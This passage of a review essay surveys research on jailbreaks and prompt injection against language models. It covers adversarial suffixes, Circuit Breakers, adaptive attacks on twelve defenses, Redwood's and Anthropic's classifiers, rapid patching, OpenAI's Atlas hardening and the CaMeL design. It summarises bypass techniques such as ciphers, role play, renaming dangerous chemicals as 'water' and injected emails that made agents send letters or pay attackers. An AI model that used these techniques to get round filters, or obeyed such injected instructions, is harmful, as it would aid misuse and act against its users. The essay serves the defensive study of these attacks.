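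This pattern may reflect the models' training data more than any general property of language models. Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which could explain why the suffixes worked so well against OpenAI's models. Transfer also improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, even as the suffixes became more effective against the open models. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Early in the search, the suffixes seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share, and later they exploit peculiarities of the open models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such attacks transfer reliably from open models to closed ones.

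The other explanations account for some of this. The search was for suffixes that make the model begin by agreeing, which is a good target if safety training works mainly on the first few tokens. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix on the smallest Qwen model. It almost eliminated the activity along the refusal direction, while random text of the same length did not. The parts of the network that normally take information from the harmful request and contribute to that direction drew mostly on the suffix instead.

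So researchers can partly explain an attack they cannot read. But this analysis covers one suffix and one model, and it doesn't explain why that string has this effect or why it should work on a model with different weights. A defender who understands a readable jailbreak can think of variations on it, but can find new suffixes only by running another search.

### Circuit Breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) is the clearest attempt to build a defense on a model's internal workings. The method changes the internal representations that lead to harmful text, rather than teaching the model to refuse. If the model starts to write something harmful, its internal activity should move away from its usual course and the answer should break down, ideally regardless of the prompt.

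The training changed the representations as intended. When the researchers gave the trained model the beginning of a harmful answer, its internal activity pointed in a different direction from the original model's and often became much stronger. They also compared the method with a monitor that reads the representations and stops the answer when it detects harm.

The circuit breakers paper claimed high robustness even against attackers who can change the numbers that represent the input, which gives them far more freedom than choosing words. About a month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100 percent success rate after a few simple changes to an existing attack of this kind. Nasr and colleagues later broke the defense with ordinary text too, succeeding on every request they tried from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

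Those breaks show that moving the representations found in training left other ways to produce the same text, but they do not refute the idea that harmful answers depend on identifiable internal representations. The later finding that many directions can control refusal suggests a possible reason why other ways remained, although nobody has shown that it explains this failure.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

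Circuit Breakers was one of twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025. They used several kinds of automated search, adjusted to each defense, and recruited people to attack some defenses by hand. The table shows the main results for the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues group Circuit Breakers with defenses that train on known attacks, but it has its own row in the table because it works differently.

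| Approach | Defense | Meant to stop | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Changing internal representations | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
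| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | 90% or more |
| Filters | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret test | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret test | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

The rates come from different tests, so they are not a ranking of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

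Prompting defenses add text that directs the model's attention. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are based on the idea that an injected instruction works by distracting the model from its task. Ready-made attacks succeeded against these defenses as rarely as 1 percent of the time. But an attack can present its instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, as in the Slack example, and then a reminder of the task does not help. RPO uses a search to optimize a protective text, but only against a limited range of attacks.

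StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of prompt injection. The attacks that succeeded against them mostly imitated messages from the system that runs the model, which the training had not prepared the models for. Mismatched generalization would predict this failure. Adversarial training on images had also failed when the attacks used in training were fixed or weak.

Filters are separate models that check text for signs of an attack. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office policies, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless text. PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best, already reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74 percent to 39 percent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

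The last two defenses rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions. The search succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time without any information about the defense, and 95 percent of the time once the attacker knew how MELON worked.

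The results also varied with the underlying model. Even without a defense, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every ready-made injection, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 75 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Spotlighting, the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would have raised these rates, but they did not run one.

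### Whether explanations produced better defenses

The results for the twelve defenses don't suggest that understanding a mechanism leads to a stronger defense. Circuit Breakers, the defense most clearly based on a model's internal workings, failed on every HarmBench request tested. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also started from an idea about why attacks succeed, and did no better than the filters. With so few defenses and such different tests, this is weak evidence that explanations don't help at all. It is better evidence that a defense based on a plausible explanation still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it.

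The deeper safety training developed by Qi and colleagues is the strongest evidence that an explanation led to a better defense. It used no examples of the optimized suffixes but still reduced their success, which would not be expected of a patch for one known attack. However, it was not among the twelve defenses, and suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, which is too many when an attacker can query the model repeatedly.

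The explanations were more useful for predicting which defenses would fail. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that training against particular attacks would not be enough. Anil and colleagues could tell from α that training on short attacks would only increase the length an attack needed to succeed. A developer can use such predictions to abandon a weak defense before releasing it and to decide which attacks to test a new one against.

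### People and automated search

A simple gradient search usually attacks image classifiers better than any person could, but in 2025 people were better at attacking language models in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition covered only prompt injection, so it does not show whether people were also better at jailbreaks.

In 29 scenarios, the participants and an automated search attacked the same combinations of model and defense. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent within 800 attempts per scenario. The comparison favors the participants, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the search did better than the other two.

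Most attempts failed. Against assistants protected by MELON, between 0 and 2.4 percent of attempts worked, depending on the model. A defense could therefore look very strong to someone who measured only the average success rate, even though a determined group would eventually get through.

Nasr and colleagues give several reasons why automated search had trouble. Changing a word can have a large and unpredictable effect on a language model, so gradients are a poor guide. A search also needs a measure of progress, but an attack often just succeeds or fails. When the researchers added a more detailed score, the search sometimes raised it without producing a real attack. Human attackers could reconsider the situation and invent a different pretext.

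In this 2025 result, the best individual beat a single run of the automated search by only six percentage points, and the search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much weaker model than those available now, to suggest new attacks. The Claudini experiments of 2026 compared attack algorithms designed by AI agents with other algorithms and not with people, so they do not show whether people are still ahead. Even so, developers should no longer assume that a defense is safe from automated attacks because 
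getting around it takes human ingenuity.

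## Narrower goals: one behavior or one class of harm

Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections in general. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, and Anthropic each tried a narrower goal. Redwood wanted a story-writing model that almost never described an injury. Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work for most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Both used classifiers to filter a model's text and paid people to attack them, but Anthropic came much closer to its goal.

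### A story writer that should not hurt anyone

Redwood was interested in future systems for which a single failure could be a catastrophe. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied a harmless substitute. A language model added a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier rejected the new sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury to any character, and the model then generated another. Each injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe. Attackers could write any text they liked, rather than being limited to small changes as in attacks on images.

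The first classifier learned from 166,210 labeled excerpts. Three rounds of attack followed:

1. Contractors wrote excerpts that described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5 percent for injury.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

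After each round, people labeled the new excerpts and the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. The highlighting came from the classifier's gradients, so the contractors had some of the advantages of a white-box attacker.

The training made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes.

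The final system rejected every sentence with a score above 0.18 percent, including about a quarter of harmless text. This barely affected quality because the model could write another sentence to replace a rejected one. People comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one 49.4 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality.

But the benefit did not show up in ordinary text either. Among 100,033 new excerpts not written as attacks, 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Two misses in 100,033 excerpts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 14,000, so even a large improvement could have gone undetected.

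### Redwood's later view and its critics

Redwood's first announcement made the project sound more successful than it was. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, says the project went "kind of surprisingly badly". He and Greenblatt recall that people complained about the announcement and that the team published a correction with an apology.

The team had hoped for a classifier in which it could find no failures. After the paper came out, one member used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

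The contractors' incentives help explain this failure. They had to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. In one, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies he has died. Training on such examples did not make the classifier catch every blatant injury. The team also suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style, which would make the longer times a poor measure of its robustness against other attackers.

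Outside critics called the result unsurprising after nearly a decade of broken defenses. They thought Redwood would have saved time by reading earlier research more closely or consulting specialists, especially since it had put no limit on the attacker's inputs. A researcher who advised Redwood's follow-up work replied that people can say this about any ambitious project once it has failed. He thought the team chose a good problem but took too long to notice that its methods were not working. Another defender valued the project as practice in finding failures, a skill that does not improve automatically as models do.

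Both sides think Redwood could have learned the same lesson sooner, so they agree on more than the exchange suggests. Shlegeris now wishes the group had begun with a one-month project, which would have wasted little time if it failed.

Redwood chose the injury task because people without special training could recognize the failures and fairly small models could do it acceptably. Redwood missed the milestone, and looking back, the team presumed that success would have required new robustness techniques, which might have been useful elsewhere. The task closely resembles the later work on jailbreak classifiers, but Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, who helped lead that work, and reports that Redwood's project had little influence on Anthropic's system.

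### Universal jailbreaks as a target

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on preventing people without scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than on stopping every harmful answer. Such a person needs help with many steps, cannot easily check the answers, and needs details instead of general knowledge. A jailbreak that works once is therefore much less useful to them than one that works reliably for nearly every question.

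Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model but stress that it is only an illustration. The model probably makes the defense look too strong, since attackers can retry a failed step, switch to another jailbreak or look up the missing answer elsewhere.

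### From written rules to filters

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what the filters should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers turn these rules into training data in several steps:

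1. A model without safety training writes questions that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
5. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text and train the filters on the whole collection.

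If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for examples from real attackers.

The 2025 system has two filters, both language models adapted for classification. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads only the model's answer and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The prompt filter also checks for attempts to set up a code, because the answer filter might miss harmful content in a coded reply.

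### Three thousand hours and a public challenge

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bounty program that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Answers were scored on a checklist of details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as that model's.

About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, and the often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours comes from the low end of the uncertainty range. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

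However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, too much for use in a product. The researchers then built a cheaper version aimed at chemical weapons. Its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it cost 23.7 percent more to run. The filters cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this later version.

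In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions and together spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. Successful methods included ciphers, role play, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words such as "water".

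### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that addresses this kind of disguise. Further testing had shown that attackers could split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model refer to ingredients as food flavorings. A filter that checks only the answer may then fail to flag it.

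The researchers therefore replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made attacks harder to disguise but increased compute use by half. To reduce it, they built a cascade in which a lightweight filter checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a filter that uses more compute. The first filter can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check.

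In the final version, the low-compute filter is a linear probe. The guarded model already computes long lists of internal numbers for each token it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 20,000 times less computation than running a small separate language model.

The probe has to judge unfinished answers, although its training labels describe whole conversations. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent estimate for the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position t by

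w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ), summed over every position s

Here z(t) is the averaged score, which is higher when the text looks more harmful, and τ is a constant set to 1. A position with a score of 3 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm incurs a large one.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model reads the exchange too. The system then decides by a combined score:

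z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

In a month-long trial on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal.

The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

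| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

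The advertised fortyfold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive version. Relative to the older pair of filters, it is about 29-fold. The drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent also overstates the new design's progress, because Anthropic had already reduced the older design's rate to 0.073 percent by then.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

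### Why Anthropic's target was more attainable

Anthropic's narrower definition of failure explains part of the difference. Redwood counted it as a failure if its classifier missed even one sentence that implied an injury. Anthropic's filters could let through a few dangerous answers and still meet the company's goal, as long as no single method of getting past them worked for nearly all the questions.

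The attacker's task was also harder. A story can hint at an injury in many ways, and the contractors needed only one sentence that a reader would recognize. Someone trying to make a weapon needs long, correct technical answers, and disguising them can make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly without a disguise, 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. The protection depends on the disguise, and somebody may find one that reduces the model's accuracy less.

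The two projects also differed in ways unrelated to the choice of target. Redwood's classifier had 304 million weights and sometimes failed because of poor reading comprehension. Anthropic used much more capable models, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted attacks better. Redwood's contractors could see the classifier's score and which words affected it most, while Anthropic's attackers could not. On the other hand, Redwood could discard a quarter of harmless text, which would have ruined Anthropic's product. So we cannot tell from this comparison how much of Anthropic's success came from the narrower goal. An experiment that varied only the definition of failure, keeping the same classifier and attackers' tools, would be more informative.

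### How much depends on the definition of success

In the public challenge, the number of people who broke the system depends on the definition of a break. It is 339 if one forbidden answer is enough, four if an attacker must get answers to all eight questions, and one or two if a single method must work on all eight.

Results also depend on how much detail an answer must contain. In the first bounty program, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's, but none did under the stricter standard. The automated attacks on the later version had to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, so their success rate can't be compared with the bounty results.

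Sharma and colleagues found that the best attackers often exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others asked for very long answers that happened to contain many items on the checklist. Such answers may be much less useful than their scores suggest, in which case the test exaggerated the system's weaknesses. But a relative standard can also hide a growing danger, because half the detail of a model's answer may be useless when the model is weak but could be enough to cause harm when the model is much stronger.

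Focusing on universal jailbreaks is reasonable for a developer worried about amateurs making weapons. It would be a poor choice for preventing harms that require only one answer. An expert who lacks a single piece of information, for example, does not need a universal jailbreak.

### What hours of failed attacks can establish

The time an attack takes is a useful measure because it can show progress even when every system eventually breaks. Without the tool, the time needed to break Redwood's classifier rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found for Anthropic's older pair of filters. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

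The total number of hours is harder to interpret. In the first bounty program, 4,720 hours divided among 183 people is about 26 hours each. Such a test could easily miss a weakness that takes one determined person 100 hours to find. How to interpret the total also depends on who takes part and what they earn. Participants in that program had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half the unguarded model's detail.

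The vulnerability counts are also too small for fine comparisons. At the older filters' rate, attackers would be expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in the 198,000 queries sent to the final system, and they found one. If discoveries are independent, attackers would have about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none in a system no better than the older filters. At the exchange classifier's rate, the chance is nearly 50 percent. The tests therefore give some evidence that the final system is more robust than the older filters, but almost none that it improves on the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the questions and payments between tests.

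Anthropic designed both the filters and the bounty programs, so independent attackers could be a useful check. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for attacking versions of the system, but they publish no separate figures from its tests.

The time needed also depends on the attacker's tools and information. Redwood's rewriting tool cut the time to fool the final classifier from 44 to 26 minutes. Anthropic's challenge gave participants an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. A bounty test can therefore underestimate the effort a real attack requires. But the time to find a universal jailbreak applies only to the first person who finds it. Once somebody publishes it, other people can copy it in minutes until the developer changes the filters.

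## Fast patching and system design around vulnerable models

The harm from a published jailbreak depends partly on how quickly the developer can respond. Some researchers focus mainly on responding faster because they expect attackers to eventually get past any fixed defense. Others leave the model vulnerable but design the software around it so that the model can do little damage when fooled. Fast patching can help against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, while system design mainly helps against prompt injection.

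### Retraining a filter from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a developer can get from a single successful attack. They assumed that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after the model has sent it, but not in time to stop it. Their best method has four steps:

1. Record one successful jailbreak for each attack strategy.
2. Have a language model summarize the strategy and write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
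3. Retrain the filter that reads users' prompts on these jailbreaks, mixed with harmless prompts.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

The test covered six attack strategies and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each strategy, Peng and colleagues prepared a variant that the filter had not seen. One strategy disguised requests with a letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, and its unseen variant used Morse code. Retraining the filter on one example per strategy cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of the unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

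The retrained filter let 12 percent of attacks succeed without the artificial examples and about 1.3 percent with them, averaged over familiar and unseen attacks. A rival method, in which a language model wrote search patterns to match known jailbreaks, also worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants.

The best case for collecting single exploits is that one recorded example of a cipher attack helped block attacks that used a different code, without anyone having to explain why ciphers get past a model's safety training. If the result holds in practice, developers should pay outsiders to report jailbreaks even when researchers learn nothing from the reports about how models work.

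### When a patch comes too late

A developer has to notice an attack before patching it. Peng and colleagues expect fast patching to work best when most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use much the same strategies as attackers. If an attacker finds an unusual method and keeps it private, the developer may have nothing to train on.

The developer must also be able to tolerate the first successful attack. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, a patch will come too late to prevent it. Fast patching is more useful when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or tries a new jailbreak on minor requests before using it for something dangerous. Anthropic's filters against universal jailbreaks rely on a similar assumption.

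Finally, fast patching works only if the next attack resembles the last one. Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and they warn that an attacker who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. The Go experiments give some reason to worry, because new versions of the ring attack still beat KataGo even though training it against any fixed attack took little compute. Attackers can also target the retraining. *Rapid Poison* describes how prompt injection can slip misleading examples into the filter's training data.

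Constant patching makes a commercial system harder to study, and Rando and colleagues point out that outsiders may be testing several filters along with the model. But researchers can still study how quickly defenses adapt by running controlled experiments. Peng and colleagues kept the models and attacks the same and varied how many examples the defender saw. Their benchmark measures how far a defense generalizes from known attacks, which cannot be measured by the success rate on those attacks alone.

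### Finding injections before outsiders do

OpenAI tries to patch some attacks before anyone uses them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this work on Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it for attacks that worked. Before submitting an injection, this model can test it in a simulator and revise it after reading the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

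In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still succeed.

In 2026 OpenAI used an attacker model called GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. In the 2025 competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group still did better than an automated search.

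The training worked much better against attacks sent directly through the chat than against attacks hidden in material an agent was processing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77 percent of its hidden ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A later model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of hidden ones, according to October figures from OpenAI given in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

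A failure rate of 2.87 percent is low for a single email but not for a persistent attacker. If 100 attempts each had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one injection will probably resist a close copy of it. But an attacker can send many different emails at almost no cost.

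### A planner that never reads the email

An ordinary agent puts the user's request and the email it is reading into the same prompt. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed dividing the work between two models, only one of which would read untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich turned this idea into a system called CaMeL. It has three parts:

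- **The planner** is a language model that sees the user's request but not the contents of emails or web pages. It writes a short program that carries out the request.
- **The reader** is a second language model, which extracts particular facts from untrusted text. It cannot send messages, move money or use any other tool.
- **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may see it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. Before each action, it checks the labels against a written policy.

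Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice that a plumber has emailed. The planner might write:

```
email   = find_email("plumber invoice")
account = reader("Which account should be paid?", email)
amount  = reader("How much is due?", email)
send_money(account, amount)
```

An attacker has emailed a fake invoice with the attacker's own account number. The email also contains hidden instructions to forward the user's whole inbox. An ordinary agent might follow them, but they have no effect here because the planner never receives them, the program has no step that forwards anything, and the component that reads the email has no tools.

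The fake account number is harder to stop, because the reader is supposed to extract an account number from the email. Willison's original design would have paid the attacker, a flaw he learned of from the CaMeL paper. In CaMeL, the interpreter knows that the number came from an email. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a policy that covers this case. In simplified form, it is

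send_money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

The arrow means that any payment must satisfy the condition on the right. This one does not, so the interpreter blocks it. A policy could also have the interpreter ask the user to approve the payment.

The same rule would block a genuine invoice, since its account number and amount also come from an email. A looser policy could let the program take the amount from the email but require the plumber's account number to come from the user's saved contacts. The attacker could then inflate the payment but not redirect it. CaMeL can enforce either policy, but someone has to decide which risk is acceptable.

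### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in email, banking, Slack and travel planning. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a 67 percent completion rate for CaMeL with its strict default policy. They argue that many failures come from treating all untrusted data as equally dangerous, even when the agent is only reading a calendar.

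*AutoDojo* (2026) compares newer models on AgentDojo tasks with and without the CaMeL defense. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell from 77.2 to 52.6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 89.5 to 38.6 percent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Attack success also fell, from at least 6.9 percent to 1.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from at least 16.5 percent to under 1 percent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

Other papers describe a smaller loss in task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss modest and reports that CaMeL is much more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. The two models above are small, low-cost versions, and the planner has to write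 a correct program without seeing the data it will process. A stronger model might lose less performance.

CaMeL's advantage is clearest when the attacker supplies false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on AgentDojo. Planted instructions succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time even without an added defense, apparently because developers had trained the underlying model to resist them, but false data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. Separating the planner from the reader lowered this to 25 percent, and only CaMeL's strict mode lowered it to zero. With the other defenses, between 22.2 and 50 percent of the false-data attacks succeeded.

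Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a program pays one of two saved accounts depending on what an email says. Neither account number comes from the email, but the email still determines who gets the money. Strict mode checks for this influence before allowing the payment.

### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL is one of several designs that follow the same principle. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, most of them simpler than CaMeL. A customer service bot, for example, can choose from a fixed list of actions without reading the results. An agent that collects invoices can give each file to a separate model that may only answer yes or no. A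 malicious file can then be wrongly accepted as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent open other files.

These designs deliberately limit what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

Even a narrow agent can pass on false information. If a user asks an agent protected by CaMeL to send today's schedule to their boss, an injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can change the schedule the boss receives. A summary of a misleading web page can also be wrong. CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so an attacker can reach the planner by getting the user to paste in malicious text. For the same reason, CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

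Information can also leak without any forbidden action. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

The policies are another weak point. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. If the system keeps asking for approval instead, people start to click "yes" without reading. CaMeL's policies also apply to one action at a time, so they cannot easily express a requirement such as closing every security ticket before the job ends. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, though this check may reject some safe programs.

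Researchers who design systems around a vulnerable model can measure progress by how many useful tasks an agent completes while security rules are enforced. A rule that the contents of an email may not determine who receives a payment covers even injections that nobody has thought of yet, so researchers do not need to collect examples or explain why the model follows them. A high completion rate under such rules would be a clear intermediate milestone, but it would not make the underlying model more robust.

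### Official statements and current practice

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models do not enforce this separation, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way. The agency advises restricting the system with ordinary software. For instance, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Organizations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may need to do the job without a language model.

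Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called it an "unresolved problem". Debenedetti and colleagues also wrote that CaMeL had not fully solved the problem, mainly because of the policies it requires. A system like CaMeL can still give guarantees, but they cover particular actions and not everything an injection might do.

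As OpenAI described it in December 2025, Atlas combines fast patching with limits on what the agent can do. The agent asks for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email, and users can run it without logging in to their accounts. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions instead of telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. These measures reduce the damage from a successful prompt injection, but several depend on the user's attention.

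Restrictions outside the model can also have flaws. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had used HTML pop-ups to bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reach a user's entire chat history. OpenAI had to patch this flaw as well.

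## The dispute over which problems to work on next

Fast patching and limits on what an agent can do reduce the damage from attacks, but the model stays vulnerable, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some advise choosing goals that don't require fixing the model. Others want to start with small problems where progress is easy to measure, while their critics would keep working on the attacks that real systems face.

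### Problems that contain the adversarial-example problem

Carlini gave his 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. He presented his own field's slow progress as a warning, since their problem was harder and they perhaps had less time. He advised them not to choose a goal that was a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, because then "you're going to lose".

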